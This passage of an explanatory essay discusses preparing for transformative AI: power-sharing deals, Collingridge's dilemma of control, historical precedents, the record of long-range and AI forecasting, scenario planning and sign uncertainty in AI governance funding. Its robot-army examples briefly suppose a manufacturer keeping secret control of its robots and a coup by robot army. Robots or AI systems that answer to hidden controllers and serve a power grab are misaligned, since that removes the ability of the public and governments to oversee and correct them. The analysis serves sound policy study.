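Before either country has won, both prefer the deal, the weaker one by a wide margin. But once the stronger country has won, it values keeping everything at 1 and sharing at 0.89, so it has no reason to sign. Even a superintelligence couldn't fix this then, because both sides would already know who had won.

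By the same calculation, the winner would gain by breaking its promise, so the deal would need some means of enforcement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very challenging, and hope that AI itself will help. The square root is also an optimistic assumption about rulers, since one who wants to dominate the world for its own sake may value a fifth of it at much less than a fifth of the whole. The example is therefore better evidence that some opportunities expire than that this deal is achievable. It also suggests that research on how to make the promise enforceable can't wait.

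### Changing the help that AI gives

Even people who plan to rely on superintelligence to solve these problems can work in advance to improve the help it provides. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, early work can change when that help arrives, what kind of help it is and who receives it.

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests that people could get AI capable of big-picture strategy 3 to 6 months sooner, partly by collecting examples of good reasoning to train it on. At a pace of a century's progress per decade, six months is worth about five ordinary years. AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and the norms they adopt now might carry over to much more capable AI advisers. Those norms could affect whether an adviser tells a politician how to outmanoeuvre a rival, or refuses and offers advice only on what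 would be good for the public. Early decisions about access matter as well, because if only the heads of a few AI companies had such an adviser, the rest of society would struggle to hold them to account.

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that there is limited value in preparing for nanotechnology and technology for shaping people's preferences, both of which they expect to arrive late, though they would like a few people to become experts anyway. Forethought is much less confident in space governance than in its other proposals, because space may become relevant only late in the process. It has three full-time scholars on a six-month fellowship on the subject, and hopes to become more certain.

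For topics in the middle, it helps to estimate the chance that AI will help in time. For example, a legal scholar might be studying whether digital minds should be able to own property. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on the question before any court needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will do none, the scholar's work keeps about half its value. With a 90% chance of that help, the work keeps about a tenth of its value.

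Losing half the value of the work because AI could do it later isn't a good reason to change topic, since most people are more than twice as good at some subjects as at others. Losing 90% usually is, but that is a lot to expect. AI would have to become good at legal philosophy early enough and be available to whoever needed the answer. Forethought expects AI's skill in philosophy and strategy to keep lagging behind skills that are easier to train, because there are few great examples to learn from and the answers are hard to grade. AI might therefore replace most accountants some time before it can work out what anyone owes to an AI system.

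### Whether research would help anyway

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* accepts that these problems are serious but argues that research is the wrong response, because people won't solve them in time if transformative AI arrives within a decade. Some of the problems resemble philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in 300 years, and getting even one of them wrong could be catastrophic. If there were five such problems, for example, and researchers had an independent 70% chance of solving each, they would have a 17% chance of solving them all.

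The author is hardly more hopeful about leaving the problems to AI. The essay's argument is that AI will probably be better at AI research than at philosophy, so an intelligence explosion would come before the philosophical answers. Even an AI that found the right answer might not act on it. The author points out that factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers agree it is wrong. On balance, the author prefers a pause in AI development but doubts that anyone could achieve one.

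The 17% estimate is probably too pessimistic, because success on one problem should help with the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about society in general. If AI improved people's collective reasoning, for example, they would be less likely to mishandle the remaining challenges. The essay also judges research by whether it solves a problem completely, but a finance ministry with a decent plan could spare its country a debt crisis without working out what a just economy looks like. The essay's pessimism is much harder to answer for moral questions, such as what people owe to digital minds, because three more years of papers may leave everyone about as divided as before. But a pause would also need research to work out what the inspectors would check.

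### Steering a technology before anyone understands it

In 1980 David Collingridge described this difficulty for technology in general and called it the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote his description in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

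Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time cities were full of fumes, people had arranged their homes, roads and jobs around driving.

The nearsightedness Ord describes is half of this dilemma. The other half is that a question can become easy to answer only after the answer has stopped being useful, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to wait. For example, a ministry that learns whom its robot soldiers really obey by watching them put down a protest would have excellent evidence but very few ways to act on it.

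Genus and Stirling complain that writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, including his ways round it. He looked for decisions that people could correct later, which is less demanding than predicting the future. For example, he advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small units to a few huge ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. The defence ministry could follow this advice without a theory of robot loyalty. It could buy from three manufacturers on two-year contracts and keep enough human soldiers to manage without the robots.

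That is sensible when somebody will still be free to correct the mistake. It helps much less against lock-in, because a ruler who has used the robots to abolish elections has also removed the people who would have cancelled the contract. Early thinking, even if it is poor, is therefore most justified on questions about what could become irreversible.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines where the dilemma causes the most trouble in practice. Risk management has tended to work better when people understand how the harm occurs, when precautions are built into equipment and routines, or when the danger comes from scientific research itself. It has tended to work worse when the cause is newly discovered, when the risk depends heavily on how people and politicians react, or when the technology is broad and hard to define. The long-run outcomes of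 transformative AI have nearly all of the features associated with worse risk management.

### Acting early and acting late

Three well-known episodes show how early and late action can turn out, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't establish which usually works better.

The meeting at Asilomar in California is the usual example of acting early. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked other scientists to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for the more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year. These were correctable, as Collingridge recommended, and the NIH relaxed them as the danger came to look smaller.

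Asilomar took place when there was hardly a biotechnology industry, but the scientists had already been combining DNA for about three years and knew what the procedures involved. The danger came from their own laboratories, so they could suspend it by stopping work. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Because they dealt with the immediate hazard and left the long-run outcomes to others, Asilomar is a good precedent for testing AI models but a poor one for deciding who should hold power after transformative AI arrives.

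The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard acted much earlier but failed. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split, and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939 he asked physicists in America and France not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. Enrico Fermi thought the danger remote but reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, the Americans then published too, and German scientists alerted their government. American physicists did not organise to hold such papers back until 1940, when Europe was at war.

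Szilard was right about the technology and understood the mechanism better than almost anyone. But he couldn't persuade every competent laboratory to act on a danger that most of them considered far-fetched, and a single refusal was enough to defeat the plan. An agreement between AI companies to withhold a dangerous method would have the same weakness.

The Nunn–Lugar programme to secure the Soviet nuclear arsenal is the best example in favour of acting late. According to Open Philanthropy, Ash Carter presented the task force's report to the two senators in early November 1991, at a meeting the Carnegie foundation's president had arranged. Nunn later said it had an "astounding effect" on him. The senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme, Carter helped draft the bill, and Congress passed it before the end of the year.

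Nobody could have written that report in 1981, or needed to. Carter was a physicist who had spent years studying how nuclear weapons are controlled, and had written about missile defence for the Office of Technology Assessment. The foundations had money to spend, and the senators knew the subject. This expertise and money are what Ord calls general purpose resources, which are least affected by nearsightedness because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter.

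So the lesson might be to train experts early but wait to write the plans. That works less well for AI, because AI expertise goes out of date faster. A warhead Carter had studied in 1985 was still the same in 1991, whereas someone who knew the leading AI models of 2020 would have had to learn most of the subject again by 2026. Knowledge of how ministries, treaties and armies work should last longer, although transformative AI may change those too.

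### If crunch time has begun

In 2021 Muehlhauser gave longtermists advice that closely fits the Nunn–Lugar story. Since the field had no agreed goals, he suggested that they build credibility, "both deserved and perceived", through many years of dedicated service while they kept studying the problem. They could then help during crunch time, when people make the decisions that most affect the outcome of transformative AI.

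He guessed that if crunch time came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the decisions to fall to policymakers in the United States, China and a few other places, technology companies with very large amounts of computing power, and perhaps a few chipmakers.

By those guesses, crunch time could already have begun, and on the shortest timelines it probably has. The value of the advice now depends on how long the period lasts. Suppose a new graduate needs eight years, until 2034, to reach a post where ministers listen. If crunch time began in 2025 and lasts two years, the graduate will arrive about seven years too late. If it lasts fifteen, the graduate will have six years left. The advice therefore remains reasonable for someone who expects the longer period but is close to useless for a graduate who expects the shorter one.

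People who took the advice in 2021 are in a better position. They have had five years to earn a reputation, and some of them must now be advisers who draft ministers' briefings. Their difficulty is knowing when to use their credibility. It is always tempting to keep quiet until the next promotion, but Muehlhauser himself warned that many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time, when it is hard to tell which ones they are.

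People will also lose some kinds of influence if they wait to use them. Technical staff at AI companies can put pressure on their employers because staff are hard to replace, but they will lose most of that leverage once AI can do AI research. Forethought therefore proposes a coalition of machine learning researchers who would agree in advance to act together, for example by boycotting a company that crossed certain red lines. Engineers who wait until they are senior to join might no longer be needed by their companies by then.

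Muehlhauser's advice may have contributed to the scarcity he had described a few months earlier. He said that people could also do research to clarify strategy, but cautioned that several people, himself included, had tried without making it much clearer. Someone who cared about the long run and listened to him might well have taken a government job and left the research to others. If many people did the same, the field's well-placed officials would have very little to recommend.

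Carter had both the standing to get a meeting and a report to bring to it. *Superintelligence 29* reports that Bostrom similarly advised both building up a base of capable people and doing strategic analysis. An official on a 120-day task force needs a study that already exists. Omar could write one on who should command robot soldiers in a year, and if he started now, it would be ready for the next task force.

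## How well anyone can forecast this far ahead

To write that study, Omar would have to make assumptions about what robot soldiers can do, whether armies have bought them, and who holds power afterwards. Muehlhauser's fourth reason for the scarcity of research on long-run issues is that they may be impossible to forecast, even roughly. If they are, Omar could spend a year writing advice for conditions that never occur.

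People who forecast the future of AI may be forecasting any of three things, and their records at them are very different:

- When will AI have a certain ability, such as doing an infantry soldier's job? Forecasters have published many predictions about what AI will be able to do, and some of the short-range ones have come due.
- What will society do in response? Armies might buy the robots, or voters might insist on a ban. Nobody has a record on how countries respond to transformative AI, but political forecasters have one on elections, wars and borders, mostly over periods of up to five years.
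- What lasting state will result, such as who commands the robots in 2080? Nobody has a record on this at all.

Correctly predicting what a technology will be able to do may not help much in predicting who will have it or how they will use it. Szilard foresaw the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but he could hardly have worked out from the physics that only nine countries would have nuclear weapons ninety years later, or that nobody would use them in war after 1945.

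Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction between AI having an ability, organisations using it, and society starting to change as a result. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to show the productivity gains from electricity. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The last of these three stages begins when the effects on the economy or national security become measurable, which is still well short of a lasting outcome.

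### What old forecasts can teach

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate past forecasts of ten years or more had been, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, but it could do nothing else, and the forecast doesn't specify whether such a machine would count. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to judge (the true figure was about 6.1 billion).

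Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly if they gave each a 90% chance. There was usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with either, such as an extension of the existing trend. Without one, a forecaster can build an excellent record by predicting only easy things.

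The forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever checked the results. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but that was hard to learn from too.

It is still unclear whether long-range forecasting works, because hardly anyone has checked old forecasts against what happened. The review is probably why Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 only that the issues *may* be impossible to forecast. A researcher who hears that nobody can predict these things has a reason to choose another subject, but might decide to start checking forecasts after learning how few people have done it.

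A proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock started a small one in 1988.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988, and 34 in 1997, for the chances of various political events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year answers came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored them. (Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the analysis, and they write that it might never have appeared without Muehlhauser's prodding.)

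Both groups judged how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the claim with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The 1988 group included 4 nuclear specialists, meaning people whose professional work covered the subject. The 1997 group included 11, along with 9 specialists on borders.

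Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave Pakistan a 90% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power would score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 once it did, and one who gave it a 20% chance would score 0.64. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

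| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: everyone else | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: everyone else | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows show the score a forecaster would have got by giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that changed. Over 25 years, that share was 12% for nuclear weapons and 23% for borders. Nobody could have known those shares in advance, so beating the base-rate scores was an achievement.

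The nuclear specialists forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 9% to the others. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters.

Specialist knowledge made no difference on the border questions. Specialists gave the changes that happened within 25 years an average chance of 37%, and everyone else gave them 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas the causes of border changes are much less clear. If that is right, forecasting AI's capabilities may be more like the nuclear questions, and forecasting how countries will respond to AI may be more like the border questions. But nuclear engineering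 was already half a century old in 1997, and nobody understands AI nearly as well.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study is weak. The samples were tiny, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought the chance was 4% had to answer zero. Zeros made up 65% of all the answers. The results are still enough to reject the claim that nobody can forecast anything in politics 25 years ahead, a claim some sceptics had come close to making. They don't show how much else people can forecast, because Tetlock chose questions that he thought forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well.

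### Why transformative AI is a harder case

Tetlock and colleagues call borders and nuclear arsenals slow-motion variables. They chose subjects in which 5% to 25% of cases would change over 25 years. Most countries stay as they are, so a forecaster who predicted no change would have scored a respectable 0.12 on the 25-year nuclear questions. The causes of change are also fairly well known. Tetlock and colleagues think it might be possible to reproduce the specialists' forecasts by asking a few questions, such as whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind.

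Nobody has tested a list like that for transformative AI, because no country has been through it. Transformative AI by definition changes a great deal, so "no change" is not a safe forecast for the period when people most need one.

The speed of change also makes forecasting harder. Suppose a border has a 1% chance of changing each year. The chance that it changes within ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If politics sped up as much, those ten years would be like a hundred, and the chance would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Politics may speed up much less than that, but a forecaster would have to choose a number between 10% and 63% with no precedent to go by.

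Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to their results and extended them. On the extended curves, after a little more than fifty years the forecasts about borders are no better than answering 50% every time, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts are still much better than that after a hundred. Extending the curves means assuming that the world keeps changing at about its usual rate, so they are least reliable for a century that includes transformative AI.

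Forecasts are harder to score when the event has never happened. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists got the better score, but they would have got the worse one if somebody had. One outcome can't show whether the risk was small or the world was lucky. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have the same problem. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny will have the better record every year until a catastrophe happens, whether or not they were right about the risk.

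A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Sarma and colleagues point out that Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady rate, became a schedule that chipmakers tried to meet. A forecast of long-run outcomes could do the opposite and prevent what it predicts. If Omar predicts a coup by robot army and parliament responds by changing who commands the robots, his prediction will turn out wrong because it led parliament to prevent the coup.

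### The record on AI itself

One test of forecasts about AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for persuading one another.

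Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that the participants had put on the AI progress that actually occurred:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
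| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the people with the best forecasting records did worse. But all four questions were about the same technology, and anyone who failed to foresee how fast language models would improve was likely to get all of them wrong. The results in the table are therefore closer to one large forecasting error than to four independent ones.

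Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts expected more than the superforecasters did from climate technology too, but there it made them less accurate. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all participants' answers was much more accurate than a typical participant's answer, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

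The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views about the distant future deserved more trust, but participants who had done well on the 38 questions gave about the same range of answers as everyone else on the risks humanity faces by 2100. So far, then, nobody can settle an argument about the long run by pointing to who was right about 2025. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

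Forecasts of AGI's arrival have no track record, because people don't agree that it has arrived. The closest substitute is an analysis, cited by Sarma and colleagues, of 95 old predictions about when advanced AI would come. In it, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. People also tended to say that AGI was 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction, though the data on this are limited.

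The methods have become more elaborate since then, but Sarma and colleagues still consider them immature. A few people or a single team built each of the most influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. Some of the models depend on guesses about the human brain's computing power that differ by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues also rate how robust each signal is, meaning how consistent and independent the evidence is. They give high ratings to the growth in computing power, investment in AI, and the shift of forecasts toward earlier dates, and low ratings to specific dates and economic predictions. None of their signals covers lasting outcomes, such as who ends up with power.

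### Ignoring AI was also a forecast

AI moved faster than people expected in 2022, but forecasters can also overestimate its pace. Progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI Futures Project's scenario had predicted. These errors are a reason to consider a wider range of dates, including later ones.

The difficulty of forecasting is a poor reason to leave AI out of a plan altogether. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that anyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what is likely to happen. Suppose that in 2022 an education ministry wrote a ten-year plan for mathematics coursework that assumed no machine could do it. The ministry would in effect have given roughly a 0% chance to the kind of progress that led to the Olympiad gold medal. A 0% forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts'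 8.6% scores 0.84, which are also terrible but no worse than the ministry's. A ministry that took the experts' figure seriously would at least have addressed AI briefly in its plan.

A researcher might have thought AI quite likely to arrive soon and still have studied malaria, because they were good at that or doubted they could affect AI. The argument that ignoring AI meant giving it zero probability applies only to people whose plans would have been different if they had expected AI to improve.

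Assuming that nothing will change is a sensible way to plan for most subjects, and it was one of the simple rules that individual forecasters failed to beat. But an average score counts every question equally, and a finance ministry should not. A ministry that is right about 37 questions but fails to foresee the loss of its income tax revenue could be unable to pay pensions, despite its good average.

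### Whether AI will forecast better

AI may become good enough at forecasting to make some of these questions easier. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. AI systems have nearly caught up already. In December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual bot.

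Other comparisons gave similar results. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, although the human answers it used were from 2024. In September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

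These contests are about the near future. A typical question, according to Metaculus, is how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. If AI improved on superforecasters by the same factor of five, it could forecast about four years ahead as reliably as an ordinary forecaster does two months ahead. That would cover a minister's whole term, but not much of what follows transformative AI, and the factor of five may not hold over longer periods.

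Omar also wants to know how the chance of a coup would change if parliament, rather than the president, had to approve every order to the robots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions like this about a year ago, the AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts in the field think AI is still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters, but they expect it to improve gradually.

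AI could help more by shortening the wait for results. Companies that build forecasting bots already give them old data, ask them about events that have since happened, and adjust the method. In principle, somebody could train a model only on text written before 1997, ask it Tetlock's 25-year questions, and score the answers immediately. They could then test many other methods the same way, which would be a far better experiment than waiting until 2051. But they would have to keep every later document out of the training data, and they would still be measuring skill at predicting a period without transformative AI.

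### Planning without a forecast

Scenario planning is the general name for what defence planners do when they prepare for a war without agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts mainly as raw material for it. Here is how a defence ministry might go about it:

1. It picks a few futures that are plausible, would matter a great deal, and find it unprepared.
2. It works out how each of its possible plans would fare in each future.
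3. It chooses a plan that holds up tolerably in all of them, rather than the best plan for one.
4. It decides in advance what would make it think again. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI that can finish software projects of several weeks by itself, or that does more than half of AI research.

Suppose the ministry considers three plans for its army and marks each out of ten (the marks are invented):

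| Plan | Robots work and obey the law | A manufacturer keeps secret control of its robots | Robots turn out to be poor soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots only, from one manufacturer | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Robots from three manufacturers, plus human soldiers | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Human soldiers only | 2 | 8 | 9 |

The mixed army isn't the best plan in any of the three futures, but its lowest mark is 6, while the other plans could get 0 or 2. A cautious minister could choose it without estimating any probabilities. Not needing probabilities is the method's main attraction for long-run questions, since nobody has a record of forecasting the answers.

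Probabilities still matter. If the ministry were 95% sure that the robots would obey the law, and split the other 5% evenly among the other futures, the robot army would average 9.6 and the mixed one 7.0. The minister might still prefer the mixed army, because a country that loses its democracy may never get it back, but that means judging whether protection against that loss is worth a lower average score. Leaving a future out of the table also amounts to treating its probability as zero. Ten uncertainties with two possible answers each would produce 1,024 futures, so planners have to leave out nearly all of them, probably including those they haven't thought of.

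A vivid scenario can mislead people too, because each detail a planner adds makes it less likely to come true but often more convincing. The set-up also affects the advice. Sarma and colleagues describe war games from 2024 in which players' recommendations varied dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The last step, watching for signs and then thinking again, requires time to act on those signs, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too little if AGI arrives in the late 2020s.

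Scenario planning also can't supply the scores in the table. The mixed army gets a 6 in the middle column because the ministry assumes that three manufacturers are safer than one. But if each manufacturer independently had a 10% chance of keeping secret control of its robots, buying from three instead of one would raise the chance that at least one had such control from 10% to 27%. Each would supply a third of the robots, so the country would be safer only if that weren't enough for a coup.

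## Not knowing which goals would help

Buying robot soldiers from three manufacturers instead of one might make a coup more or less likely, depending on how many robots a coup would take. A minister who didn't know that number could carry out the policy perfectly and still leave the country in more danger. The minister faces sign uncertainty, meaning they don't know whether achieving the goal would do good or harm overall.

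Muehlhauser raised sign uncertainty to explain why it was hard to choose what to fund. A few paragraphs later in the same post, he listed four reasons why long-run work is scarce. Sign uncertainty isn't one of them, but it probably belongs under the "etc." that ends the list, because people who can't tell which goals would help have a good reason to work on something else.

### Two goals that could backfire

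One of Muehlhauser's examples is tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. It might make developers there more careful. It might also give an advantage to countries that typically have lower safety standards and cooperate less. Here is how the balance could tip, with invented figures:

| | Chance that regulated countries get there first | Chance of disaster if they do | Chance of disaster if others do | Overall chance of disaster |
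|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 90% | 10% | 20% | 11.0% |
| New rules, small loss of lead | 80% | 8% | 20% | 10.4% |
| New rules, large loss of lead | 70% | 8% | 20% | 11.6% |

The rules make regulated developers safer by the same amount in the second and third rows. But they reduce the overall danger only if they lower those countries' chance of developing transformative AI first by less than 15 percentage points. A lawyer could draft the rules flawlessly without knowing which row would match what happens.

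His other example is speeding up AI development in general. Faster economic growth could reduce political conflict, since a government with growing revenue can give one group more without taking from another. But faster development also leaves less time to build and test the safeguards that transformative AI will need. Both effects could be real, and nobody knows how much lost testing time a reduction in political conflict would justify.

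Muehlhauser later changed his mind about whether a similar goal would help. He explains the change in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, which Lizka (2023) reposted on a forum. In 2022 he weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. A year later he weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, though he said more analysis could change his mind again. He thought admitting more skilled immigrants might be an exception, because it moves talent around rather than creating it. But he wasn't sure, since the same people might speed up AI more in America than at home.

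### What a chance of harm does to a budget

In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy post, Muehlhauser calculates how a risk of doing harm reduces a grant's expected benefit. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose the grant has the same 40% chance of producing the benefit, but a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000, even though it is twice as likely to help as to harm.

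The table extends his example to other chances of harm, keeping the 40% chance of success:

| Chance of doing 100 units of harm | Expected benefit | Cost of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 10% | 30 units | $33,000 |
| 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | none | – |

Open Philanthropy describes its approach as hits-based giving, which means accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few great successes. This approach works well even if many grants achieve nothing, because only the money spent on them is lost, but it works much less well if grants do harm, because the harm also cancels out the benefits of successful grants.

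A funder usually has a threshold, the most it will pay for a unit of benefit before it spends the money elsewhere. Suppose the threshold is $40,000 and ten groups, two in each row of the table, each ask for $1 million to employ five people. The funder pays for the four groups in the top two rows, which creates 20 jobs instead of 50. Four of the six rejected groups were more likely to do good than harm.

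The other 30 people may never hear the phrase "sign uncertainty". They only notice that nobody is hiring and take jobs elsewhere. Some might move into technical research, since Muehlhauser wrote that he had encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in grants to machine learning researchers working on alignment.

The same arithmetic also supports hiring people to find out whether a grant would help or do harm. At a threshold of $40,000, the funder rejects a grant from the third row and gains nothing. If a study could show beforehand whether the grant would do harm, the funder would go ahead 80% of the time and still get all 40 units of expected benefit. It would spend $800,000 on average, which could have bought 20 units elsewhere, so the study would be worth the other 20 units, or $800,000. A study with only a one-in-ten chance of giving a reliable answer would still be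 worth $80,000, and more if the answer affected several grants.

Open Philanthropy spent some of its money on research into which goals would help, and some on scholarships and career advice, which are useful whichever goals turn out to be right. It had no concrete list of goals in 2020 because, Muehlhauser wrote, the team's expectations about them were still changing.

### Why the uncertainty was hard to reduce

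The second of the three bottlenecks Muehlhauser listed in 2021 was that his team didn't know which intermediate goals were worth funding, or even which would do more good than harm. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing the question with other veterans of the field. They agreed on very little, and disagreed about whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps partly because the field had more veterans by then. Agreement had also been harder to reach than in longtermist work on pandemics.

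He thought a funder could act without everyone agreeing. Open Philanthropy could have backed a goal that others disputed if its own staff had been confident enough. He took the disagreement as a sign that the underlying questions were hard to settle with evidence.

Muehlhauser's third bottleneck was that he couldn't easily give the problem to anyone else. Suppose a funder asks an economist whether the government should subsidise chip factories. The economist will probably study prices, jobs and security of supply, and could do it very well. But the funder wants to know how the factories would affect the outcome of transformative AI, which might depend on how many months sooner it arrived and who controlled it. Muehlhauser found that people approach a question differently depending on which outcomes they have in mind. In a minority of cases, spreading the research could also be dangerous.

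These bottlenecks make each other worse. Few people care mainly about the long run, and those few can't delegate the work of choosing goals. Without clear goals, a funder can't pay the many capable people who would pursue them for other reasons.

One reader, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, replied that this work was neglected rather than hard. The reader would have expected a serious attempt by longtermists to choose goals to include lists of options, scenario planning and tabletop exercises, but had seen very little of any of them. Staff at several research organisations had also repeatedly told the reader that working out policies was another organisation's job. The reader had found it fairly easy to come up with a goal that looked safe, which was to equip the people with influence over AI to make good decisions when the time came. This goal led to policies such as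 ensuring clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work privately over the years, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. People disputed even the goal of making governments smarter about AI, although some objectors thought it unimportant rather than harmful. The reader noted that a smart government also needs good incentives and the freedom to act. A government that understands AI well might race harder to build it.

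Both accounts can be true. Private papers can fail to persuade their few readers while the field has barely tried the methods that the reader described. But keeping failed papers private makes the work look more hopeless than it is, because newcomers can't read the earlier attempts, find the mistakes and do better.

### Whether people agree more now

In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities ran a survey that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. It wrote to 229 people it believed knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. They said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals and described their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with good and lasting results.

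Rethink Priorities announced the survey in March 2023, but readers had to request access to the results until July. It then opened the results folder to anyone with the link, still with conditions on sharing the contents. Caution about sensitive strategy may have justified these restrictions, but they limited how much the survey could help people outside the field. The answers also predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to opinion in 2026. Even an open, recent survey could show only which goals people favour, and they might all be wrong about whether those goals would help or do harm.

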